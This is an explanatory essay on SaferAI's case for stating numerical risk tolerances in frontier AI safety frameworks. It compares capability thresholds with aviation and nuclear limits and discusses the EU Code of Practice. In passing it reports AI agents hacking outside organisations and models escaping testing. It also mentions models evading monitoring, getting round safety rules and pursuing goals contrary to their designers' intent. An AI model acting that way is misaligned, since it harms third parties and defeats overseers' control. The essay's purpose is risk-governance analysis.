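# Henry Papadatos's case for explicit risk tolerances in frontier AI safety

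## Capability thresholds and the case against relying on them alone

Henry Papadatos is the managing director of SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on managing AI risks. His OECD biography credits him with leading its ratings of how well AI developers manage risk. He and his colleagues argue that companies building the most capable AI models should first state how much risk of serious harm they accept, as a probability and a severity, and then derive their safety rules from that figure. The companies instead began with lists of dangerous abilities they could test for.

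Those lists appear in safety frameworks, the policies that companies publish for managing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI both published one in late 2023, and Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study that Papadatos co-authored, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies.

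Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability in a model that call for stronger safeguards once reached. Each threshold forms half of an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have named safeguards in place or pause work if a model reaches the threshold. For example, Anthropic's first policy, which the company has since revised several times, including in 2026, defined AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) as the class of models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. If tests placed a model in that class, Anthropic had to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that criminals would be unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense.

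A risk tolerance, by contrast, is the most risk that a company or a society will accept, expressed as the probability of a given harm over a given time. A hypothetical example is a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that a model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. ASL-3 did not include a figure of this kind.

### The case for thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) presents the companies' side. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its account partly describes what they were already doing.

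Part of the case for capability thresholds is that developers can test a model's abilities before anyone is harmed. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently components fail. AI developers have no such record for AI-enabled pandemics, and when they do put numbers on such risks, they usually get them by consulting experts. But they can find out before release whether a model can guide a novice through a difficult laboratory procedure. Capability evaluations test whether a model could do something if it were trying to. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, thought that developers could make these tests reliable with careful engineering and fine-tuning, meaning extra training to bring the ability out.

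Thresholds also prompt action. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the if-then form gives developers a concrete trigger for responding to dangers that have not yet appeared, so they can avoid adopting heavy safeguards years too early or delaying them until too late. Hubinger added that thresholds are easier to agree on politically, because companies and governments will more readily promise to give up something in the future than something they have now, and people who doubt that models will ever become dangerous lose nothing by agreeing to a limit they think no model will reach.

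When a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must still decide whether it may release the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further test, the "acceptable training or deployment threshold", which developers apply once safeguards are in place. Meta, for instance, might treat PhD-level expertise in biology as the ability that triggers scrutiny, then judge the risk that remains in the setting where it plans to release the model. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Testers can check whether a model has a described ability, but "sufficiently" and "appropriately" give them no standard to test against.

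### A limit proposed in 2026

Companies still favor limits based on capability. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve and that progress past each successive capability threshold should require a demonstration that "sufficient safeguards are in place". Downes concludes that this amounts to having no limits.

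In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for comparing developers' models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It is calculated by taking the probability the model gave to each word or word-fragment that actually came next, averaging the negative logarithms (this average is the "loss", or log-perplexity), and raising the base of the logarithm to that power. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. His proposal amounts to an if-then commitment triggered by a very general capability. Developers would promise not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements,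 until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone.

Most of the response concerned the choice of measure. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would place them closer to any fixed limit. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

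The most serious weakness of a threshold based on loss is that loss reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks for rewards. According to Kaplan's figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall ability that Anthropic uses internally. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. He argued that a cap on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.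 Alongside loss, he would track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Gaming is a problem for vaguer promises too. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge a perplexity limit gameable and weaker than other ways of slowing development, but harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it specifies a concrete quantity. That supports thresholds in general. But even if every developer agreed on a better index, they would still need another way to decide which safeguards are sufficient at a given reading. Neither OpenAI's two principles nor Pachocki's passage on common limits attaches a probability to any harm, and Kaplan's additional measures are also measures of what models can do.

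### Campos's objection and the replies

Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, raised this difficulty in October 2023, a few weeks after Anthropic published its first policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, written under the name simeon_c (2023), he compared the new policies with ordinary risk management, in which an organisation first defines the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept, then identifies its risks, estimates them, and reduces them to that level. Nuclear regulators use numerical limits of this kind. He argued that the AI policies skipped the first step and went straight to symptoms of risk.

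Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to persist in the real world if it copied itself out of the company's control. Campos replied that it makes an enormous difference whether "unlikely" means 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate a probability below 1 in 1,000. He raised the same problem with a proposed bioweapons threshold, which a model would cross if it could make most people with a life-sciences degree about as effective at developing a weapon as specialists with PhDs. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, he wrote, nobody can tell whether it would be acceptable for a model to do this for only a tenth of such people.

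Campos also objected that the policies contained no systematic process for finding risks their writers had not thought of. Some proposals also included what he called a "white knight clause", which lets a company proceed with a dangerous system because a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. He thought this clause cancelled the commitment, since every company regards itself as the careful one. Similar clauses have persisted. The Frontier Model Forum reports that OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor has released a comparable system without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI confirms that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledges the change publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's framework had a similar provision. These conditions are tighter than the clause Campos criticised, though "meaningfully"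 is again not quantified.

The weakest part of his post is its evidence for the size of the risk. He reported that forecasters and safety researchers around him put the annual probability of extinction caused by an ASL-3 system at several percent, and up to 5%, given the poor tests then available. He did not say how many people he had asked or how they reached their figures. He did propose a better exercise. An independent body would select forecasters and risk experts with a range of views, have them estimate quantities such as the yearly chance that a state steals an ASL-3 model, and publish the results.

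Paul Christiano and Hubinger both defended the policies that same month. Christiano, who had been helping to develop the idea, wanted regulation as well as voluntary policies, and expected the policies to help bring it about by giving the public something definite to criticise. He guessed that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold, but granted that a great deal would remain and that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" while it imposed a 1% risk of extinction. Hubinger, replying to Campos, agreed that existing policies were insufficient, but found the post frustrating because it spent nearly all its length on that point. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting such policies now makes stronger rules easier or harder to pass later. He believed it makes them easier, and took Campos to be assuming that dangerous AI would arrive too soon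 for any second round of regulation.

The replies are persuasive on political strategy, and criticising a policy's contents does not rebut them. But they do not supply the missing risk tolerance. Christiano's praise for the ASL-3 threshold illustrates the problem. He put the probability that it would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at "well over 90%". That is a judgement about residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and Anthropic's policy gave readers no way to tell whether the remaining few per cent was tolerable.

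### The implicit-tolerance argument

SaferAI made the complaint into a more general argument in a post on quantitative risk management, written around the time of Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision. It argued that when companies define a capability threshold, they choose a risk tolerance whether they realise it or not. As an illustration, it described a kind of conversation its staff said they often encountered. One person thinks ASL-3 is too dangerous because a particular scenario could kill more than a million people and is quite likely even with the ASL-3 safeguards. The other disagrees and puts the chance at about 5%. When asked whether 5% is acceptable, the second person says yes, because it would be hard to get much lower and the risk of inaction is at least as high.

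The pair began by arguing about a safety level and ended up arguing about how probable the disaster is and what probability is acceptable. The premises of SaferAI's reasoning are roughly as follows.

1. To decide that certain safeguards are enough for a model of a certain ability is to accept whatever risk remains with those safeguards in place.
2. Disputes over whether the safeguards are enough are therefore partly disputes over how much risk is acceptable.
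3. Evaluations measure what a model can do or how well a safeguard works. They cannot settle how much risk is acceptable.
4. While the accepted level goes unstated, outsiders have nothing definite to challenge.
5. So a company should state the level, and justify its thresholds and safeguards by reference to it.

The third premise is the most secure. A test might lower the second speaker's estimate from 5% to 2%, but no test could show that 2% is low enough.

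A company has certainly accepted some risk, but it may not have picked a specific tolerance, just as a driver can accept some chance of an accident without ever thinking about it. The company's biology team might settle on safeguards that leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster while its cybersecurity team leaves a 1 in 20 chance, without anyone comparing the two. The second speaker in the dialogue may have no fixed tolerance either. Someone who accepts 5% because inaction is at least as risky might accept 20% for the same reason if the alternative looked worse. This rule for comparing options resembles the "marginal" approach that the Frontier Model Forum describes, in which a developer counts only the risk that its model adds to what others have already released. The Forum warns that this can produce "risk creep". If ten successive models each added a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly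 chance of a catastrophe, each developer could call its own contribution small while the total rose by one percentage point.

SaferAI can answer that incoherence is another reason to write down a number, since doing so would expose the gap between the two teams. This seems right, but companies would then often be setting a tolerance for the first time, which is harder than disclosing an existing one, and they may not be the right party to set it. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that developers can be open about their thresholds, but that deciding how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit calls for public debate and suitable governance.

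The fourth premise is too strong if taken literally. Campos challenged ASL-3 in 2023 without a published tolerance to cite, and got an answer. But he could not show that Anthropic had broken its own standard, and the company could reject his informants' figure of 5% without saying what figure would have made it stop. A stated tolerance prevents this as long as both sides can agree on a risk estimate to compare with it. Whether anyone can estimate such risks well enough is a separate problem.

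Publishing a tolerance also carries a danger that the post does not address. Campos complained that the phrase "responsible scaling" made a high level of risk sound under control, and a number can do the same. If a company announces that it tolerates a 1% chance of mass death, and officials read the document and do nothing, they may seem to have approved the 1%. Both the size and the precision of the figure matter. The dialogue's 5% has no time period. If it is a constant yearly chance, it compounds to about 40% over ten years. Publishing only the product of probability and severity, which is how the post defines a tolerance, does not help either. A 5% chance of a million deaths and a 50% chance of 100,000 both come to 50,000 expected deaths, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

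SaferAI suspects that some companies already make such estimates privately but don't publish them because numbers seem unserious. It also suspects that competition pushes the estimates down. If so, estimates meant for publication will face the same pressure, but outsiders could challenge them.

SaferAI's proposal keeps capability thresholds, because a tolerance cannot trigger safeguards on its own. No instrument measures the probability of a catastrophe while engineers train a model. The 2024 post therefore proposes to turn the tolerance into pairs, each joining a capability threshold to an objective for safeguards. Its example pairs ASL-3 with a specified level of security, and scenarios with estimated probabilities and severities are supposed to show that the pair keeps risk within the tolerance. The framework that Papadatos published with Campos and other co-authors in February 2025 keeps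 the same if-then form. They object to thresholds set without a stated tolerance. Under their approach, Anthropic could have left the ASL-3 threshold unchanged, but it would have had to publish the level of risk that the threshold was meant to ensure. Anyone who later wanted to loosen the safeguards would have had to defend either a new risk estimate or a higher tolerance.

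## How to set a risk tolerance and who should set it

A company that accepts this argument has to decide which harm it is limiting, how severe the harm must be to count, how probable it may be, over what period, and whether the company should set the limit itself. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) offer two ways to write a tolerance down. The one they prefer, and expect the field to reach in the long term, combines a probability and a severity per unit of time, as in "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". For harms whose severity nobody can yet measure well, the company instead describes a scenario in words and puts a number only on its probability, as in "no more than 10% chance per year" that a large language model (LLM) "enables an actor to damage critical infrastructure".

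The unit used to express a risk tolerance depends on the type of harm. Campos and colleagues suggest using economic damage for cyberattacks and casualties for biological risks. A company then does not have to put a dollar value on lives, but it has several limits that it cannot add together.

The infrastructure example is least precise about severity. "Damage" could mean a few hours' outage at one water company or a month-long national blackout, so two people could both accept the 10% figure while picturing very different events. A company using this form would need to add a minimum severity, such as cutting off power to a million people for more than a day.

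A tolerance must also specify a time period, because yearly risks compound. Risks also accumulate across companies. If ten developers each ran an independent 10% risk per year, the chance of at least one such attack in a given year would be about 65%. Campos and colleagues define a tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so the ten developers' combined risk would have to stay within 10%. The framework explains how a developer can divide its own allowance among different capabilities, but not how an industry would divide a shared allowance among competing developers.

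### What aviation and nuclear regulators limit

Papadatos uses aviation as a guide to how large the probability should be. Both the framework and his own July 2025 article report that the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tolerates fewer than one catastrophic accident in a billion hours of flight. For a plane flying continuously, that limit is about one catastrophe in 114,155 years (10^9 hours / 8,760 hours per year). For a plane flying 3,000 hours a year, it is one in about 333,000 years.

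The framework's source is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), a circular that advises manufacturers on how to show that a design meets the safety rules. In it, the limit applies to each "failure condition", meaning a particular dangerous effect of one or more failures. A condition is catastrophic if it would prevent continued safe flight and landing. An aircraft can have many such conditions, and each gets its own allowance of one in a billion. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the older circular, keeps this rule and explains where the number came from:

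1. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours (10^-6).
2. They estimated that about a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave one per 10 million hours (10^-7).
3. They later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and split the allowance equally, which gave one per billion hours (10^-9) for each.

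Papadatos and his co-authors therefore describe the limit as stricter than it is. The allowance for all catastrophic system failures together was 100 times larger, about one failure per 1,142 plane-years, and it did not cover accidents with other causes. The FAA also warns that its values are not "accident-rate goals".

The yearly risk also depends on how much a fleet flies. One in a billion per hour works out to an average of one disaster in 114,155 years of continuous flight by one plane. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, it means a 1% yearly chance of disaster from a single failure condition, and the total of one in 10 million per hour means about one expected disaster a year.

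The correction weakens the case for the number but strengthens the case for the method, because the British regulators began with a total and divided it among causes, as Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do with a "risk budget". But the regulators could start from experience of past accidents, and they assumed there were few causes.

The one-in-a-billion figure also has less legal force than Papadatos's account implies. It appears only in non-binding guidance. The binding US rule requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" and forbids any single failure from causing one, so a manufacturer cannot satisfy the rule by meeting the figure alone.

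The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a different kind of limit, set relative to the risks that people already face. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If other accidents killed 1 person in 2,000 each year, this goal would allow an annual risk of 1 in 2 million. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC issued these goals as a policy statement, which influenced its regulatory decisions but was never a regulation.

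*Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), surveys tolerances for the events that most closely match the catastrophes in AI companies' policies. These events kill at least 1,000 people, which was Anthropic's definition of a catastrophic risk. The maximum tolerances ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. Levels considered "broadly acceptable" in the literature were generally 100 times lower.

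| Source | What the figure covers | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | LLM-enabled damage to critical infrastructure | 10% per year | Illustration |
| FAA | Each catastrophic failure condition | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | Guidance |
| NRC | Prompt death of an average person near a plant | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Policy statement |
| NRC | Fatal cancer in the population near a plant | 0.1% of the risk from other causes | Policy statement |
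| IAPS | Events killing 1,000 or more people | 0.01% to 0.00000001% per year | Survey of maximum tolerances |

The 10% example is 1,000 times the loosest figure in the IAPS range and a billion times the strictest. The two could be consistent, because an attack on infrastructure might kill nobody, but the example would fit even the loosest limit only if at most one such attack in 1,000 killed 1,000 people or more. Campos and colleagues require developers to justify any large departure from other industries' norms, for example with a cost-benefit analysis. They give no such justification for the 10%, which only illustrates the format, so a company should not use it as a benchmark.

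The IAPS range doesn't provide a single number either. Its ends differ by a factor of a million, so a company could find a precedent for almost any small probability. IAPS tentatively recommended that Anthropic place its ASL-4 threshold in the maximum range and its ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable one, and thought the company's thresholds at the time probably exceeded both.

### How far the analogy holds

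Because AI developers lack accident records, they have no starting figure like the British one in a million. If they instead divided an expert's guess among causes, any error in the guess would affect every share.

The harms are also harder to bound. A plane crash can kill the people aboard and some on the ground, but the risks that Campos and colleagues discuss extend to human extinction. At that scale, probability times severity depends heavily on guesses about the worst case. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion deaths adds as much to the expected death toll as a 10% chance of 100,000 deaths. Nobody can currently tell whether the chance of a billion deaths is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000, but using the higher estimate would add ten times as many expected deaths.

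A more awkward problem for the analogy is that the FAA did not apply its methods directly to software in the 1988 circular, because it judged it "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after testing. It sent manufacturers to a separate standard for software development instead. An LLM is more like that software than like a hydraulic pump. Papadatos could reply that the FAA still ranked software by the severity of the failures it could cause, and only asked for a different kind of evidence. That seems fair for software, but the 2024 circular exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability requirement altogether, because the possible emergencies are too varied for anyone to determine their probability. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for this equipment.

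SaferAI's later work gives more weight to requirements of this kind. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet in a specified scenario however unlikely that scenario is. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A reactor must prevent core damage after a sudden loss of coolant, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. Banks estimate the probability of losses, but regulators also make them show that they could survive a severe recession.

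Safety programmes vary widely in how much they rely on probabilities. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, relies on measurements and tests. It does not accept probabilistic risk assessments as evidence for certification, because nobody can verify them. Navy engineers use probabilities selectively for new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries. So an industry can control a catastrophic risk without building its system around a numerical tolerance, although SUBSAFE can do this because engineers can test a hull against a known pressure.

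Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both kinds of requirement, and that for some harms the probability "must be zero". They also explain why developers cannot yet meet a deterministic requirement. Engineers do not assemble a model from parts they can check separately. A general-purpose model can fail in too many ways for anyone to list the accidents it must survive. Models can also find ways around safety rules, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control as a test. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems whose safety developers could prove.

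A demand for zero risk is stricter than the standards in the industries used as examples. The engine test shows that an aircraft can survive one specified failure, not that it can never crash. If a regulator demanded proof of zero risk, it would have to forbid any current model capable of the harm in question, and a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 would be irrelevant. A more workable reading is that developers should guarantee particular protections where they can and use the tolerance to judge the remaining risk.

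### Where numbers fail

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., June 2025), an Oxford memo that Papadatos wrote with 14 others, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards attached to each tier. The preferred way to define the tiers depends on the kind of risk, and numbers should define them where estimates are good enough. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a promising case for this because defenders already have a baseline of attacks and systems for reporting them, and because AI will probably cause minor damage that forecasters can learn from before it causes major damage.

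For risks where the error bars are too wide, the memo recommends tiers based on scenarios, with the full scenario as the top tier and partial versions of it as the lower tiers. Unlike these tiers, the second form in the February framework still puts a probability on the scenario. If the lower tiers depend on harm that has already begun, the warning could come late. Where scenarios don't work either, the memo falls back on tiers based on capabilities.

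That last step is a significant concession, because most companies already use capability tiers, and Campos's original complaint was that nobody had tied them to an acceptable level of risk. Caputo and colleagues single out loss of control, in which an AI pursues goals contrary to its designers' intent, as a risk whose severity is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. The case for a numerical tolerance is therefore strongest in cybersecurity and much weaker for some of the worst outcomes.

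The memo adds a safety buffer: a system that falls just short of a higher tier should count as being in it. The margin should be wider where measurement is poor and where the tier is more severe. If a company tolerates a 1% yearly risk and its estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, it would have to act at an estimate of 0.1%. This lets a developer use an uncertain estimate without treating it as precise, though somebody still has to estimate how wrong it might be.

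### Who should decide

Campos and colleagues say that regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance through "democratically legitimate processes". They think companies should set it only until a regulator does, and should consult the public and document their reasons. According to the Oxford memo, regulators should decide because a developer profits from a model while other people bear much of the risk, and competition gives the developer a reason to cut corners. Caputo and colleagues add that society accepts the combined risk from all developers, which no single company is well placed to judge. To set the tolerance, they suggest surveying the people affected or inferring from past choices how much risk people accept.

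The FAA is an imperfect model for this. Its figure comes from estimates that British officials made for Concorde, and the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under it have had an acceptable record. An AI regulator could also start with a figure chosen by experts and keep it if experience supported it, but it would have to publish its first figure without that experience.

The European Union has come closest to giving a regulator this role. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its Code of Practice sets out how they can show that they comply. The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which in July 2025 meant models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In an article for AI Frontiers that month, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Papadatos, who had given feedback during the drafting, called the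 finished Code "a massive step in the right direction". Under the Code, companies would have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words, and decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice.

Papadatos's main reservation was that companies still choose what counts as acceptable risk, and the Code's final wording confirms this. In Commitment 4, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to specify their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. The Code does set some outside limits on their methods. Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least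 the state of the art. But a company can use the best available methods to estimate a risk and still set its limit too high.

Papadatos also conceded that limits set by regulators, though they would be more consistent, remain "challenging to define for all risks" while AI risk management is so young. He wanted later rules to work towards explicit limits, with the FAA's as the model. This position is more cautious and more plausible than the framework he had co-written five months earlier. A regulator could begin with cyberattacks, where numerical limits should work according to the Oxford memo, and wait to set other limits until the estimates improve.

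Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Papadatos had doubted that fines of this size would deter companies that already spend far more than they earn. Companies would find it harder to treat a loss of market access as a business expense. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models.

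The EU AI Act's first serious enforcement test concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Papadatos had pointed to a related gap, reading the Act as excluding models that a company uses only internally. By late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

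An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. Better checks would show whether a company had kept to its own criteria. But to object that the criteria were too lenient, the Commission would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, and the Code gives no figure.

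## Deriving capability thresholds and safeguards from the tolerance

Engineers need the risk tolerance in a form they can test. The framework that Papadatos and his co-authors published in February 2025 converts it into two kinds of measurement. Key risk indicators (KRIs) are proxies for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and key control indicators (KCIs) are proxies for how well safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block.

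### From a budget to a pair of thresholds

Campos and colleagues treat the tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among the capabilities it wants to build. A company that wants its model to excel at coding might allocate most of it to AI-enabled cyberattack scenarios and leave little for anything else. They want experts to guide the split but also let the company consider its strategic priorities, so its commercial plans can influence which risks the public bears.

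For each scenario the developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a model's ability could lead to harm, with a probability or size estimated for each step. For a cyberattack, the developer might estimate how many groups try, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. The developer uses the risk model to choose a KRI threshold and work out the lowest KCI threshold that keeps residual risk within the scenario's share of the budget. If the safeguards can't reach that level, the developer must pause development until they can. The pause covers development as well as release because Campos and colleagues think a loss of control could happen during training.

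Their example, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. If a model scores 60%, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of losing more than $500 million under 1%. The original sentence has "economic damages below $500M", but they presumably meant above, since limiting the chance of small losses would not limit large ones. Campos (2025), in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, describes security level 3 as protecting a model's weights from theft by anyone, including the company's own staff, except a state. That would not stop a customer from using the model to plan an attack, so a complete example would need a second safeguard.

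### An invented example

Suppose that 20 criminal groups a year each attempt one attack of the kind that the tolerance covers. Without the model, each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success. With the model's help, the chance is 0.1%. Safeguards block a share *b* of the help, so the expected number of successful attacks per year is:

20 × [(1 − *b*) × 0.1% + *b* × 0.01%]

With no safeguards, this comes to 0.02 attacks, or about a 2% chance of one in a given year. Setting the expression equal to the tolerance and solving for *b* gives the weakest acceptable safeguards.

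| Chance of success with the model's help | Tolerance per year | Share of help that safeguards must block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | None |
| 0.1% | 1% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 83% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 86% |

The top row shows the capability threshold for a 1% tolerance. Without safeguards, a model that raises the chance of success to 0.05% uses the entire tolerance, so any stronger model needs safeguards. In the third row, a developer that allocates half of its 1% to another scenario has to block 83% of the model's help in this one.

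Campos and colleagues describe how setting any two of tolerance, KRI and KCI determines the third. In the example, a 1% tolerance and a model at 0.1% require safeguards that block 56% of the help. If the best available safeguards block only half, a 1% tolerance allows no model above 0.09%. If a company releases the 0.1% model with those safeguards, it implicitly accepts a risk of 1.1% a year. Campos and colleagues expect the second calculation to matter most in practice. Few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers will usually have to take the safeguards as given and limit the model's capabilities.

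The relationship holds only while the rest of the risk model stays the same. If the AI model's release leads another 20 groups to try, the required share rises from 56% to 83%, although neither the AI model nor the tolerance has changed. This is why Campos and colleagues also want developers to track external KRIs, such as criminals' growing use of language models.

Whoever sets the tolerance must also specify whether it covers the total risk of an attack or only the risk that the model adds. Even perfect safeguards would leave a 0.2% yearly chance of an attack, because the 20 groups sometimes succeed without the model's help, so no AI developer could meet a limit on total risk below that. If the 1% covers only the added risk, blocking 44% of the model's help is enough.

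### Containment, deployment and assurance

Campos and colleagues divide KCIs into three kinds. Containment KCIs concern access to the model, mainly how hard its weights are to steal. Where no continuous measure exists, Campos and colleagues accept security levels that outsiders have audited. Deployment KCIs concern what people with access can do with the model, such as how many conversations per month get past its safety training.

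A developer needs both safeguards and security against theft, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen copy. Suppose safeguards block 90% of the help for ordinary users, but half of the 20 groups use a stolen copy. The safeguards then block only 45% of the help overall, and the risk exceeds the 1% tolerance.

A deployment test also doesn't measure *b* directly. Suppose a filter stops 90% of harmful requests and an attacker tries ten phrasings of the same request. If each has an independent 10% chance of getting through, at least one will get through about 65% of the time. The developer would need a risk model of how attackers behave to convert the filter's test score into a share of help blocked.

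Assurance KCIs apply to models that could cause serious harm by themselves. Once a model has such abilities, a capability test can no longer show that it is safe, so the developer needs evidence that it will not use them. The framework's example measure is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer to a given accuracy. Assurance KCIs are the least developed of the three types. Campos and colleagues said in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated a process that gives high assurance for large language models, and they asked developers only for credible plans to create one. They also don't explain how to convert such a percentage into a probability, given that someone who understands 90% of a network may not know whether the dangerous part is in the other 10%.

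### Why most of the work comes before training

Campos and colleagues want developers to finish most of this before the final training run begins. Strong security takes a long time to build, and a company with a finished model and a release date is under pressure to accept weaker security. Campos's talk includes a possible example. Anthropic removed insider threats from its ASL-3 security standard ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The company said it had changed its view of the threat, but Campos suspected that it had also found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

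During planning, developers can build the risk models, set both kinds of threshold and forecast which thresholds a model will cross. They can base the forecast on scaling laws, which predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. They then have to measure the KRIs during training, try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, and look for dangers that the risk models missed. For example, models unexpectedly proved able to learn from long documents supplied by the user. A model with no dangerous biology in its training data might therefore learn some from a user's documents, and its developer would have to revise the risk model.

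Scores can rise so quickly that companies need to plan early. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of Cybench in early 2025. By October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60%. A company that had adopted the fictional 60% threshold when the framework came out would have had about eight months to secure its weights.

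### Whether the estimates are good enough

The main objection, illustrated by the last row of the table, is that a company may misjudge how much its model helps attackers. If it believes that the model raises the chance of success to 0.1%, it will block 56% of the help and consider itself within a 1% tolerance. If the true figure is 0.3%, it is running a risk of about 2.8%. A threefold error would not be unusual for a new kind of attack, and the company's tests would not reveal it, because the benchmark score and the filter's performance would be exactly as planned.

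The framework acknowledges much of this. A footnote to its Cybench example describes quantitative links between capabilities and risks as "challenging" to establish with current practice and calls for better methods. The EU's Code of Practice makes some allowance for the difficulty. Campos says that companies may at first give ranges or orders of magnitude, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than 1,000 people. If the range in the invented example were 0.1% to 0.3%, a safety buffer like the Oxford memo's would mean planning for 0.3% and blocking 86% of the help.

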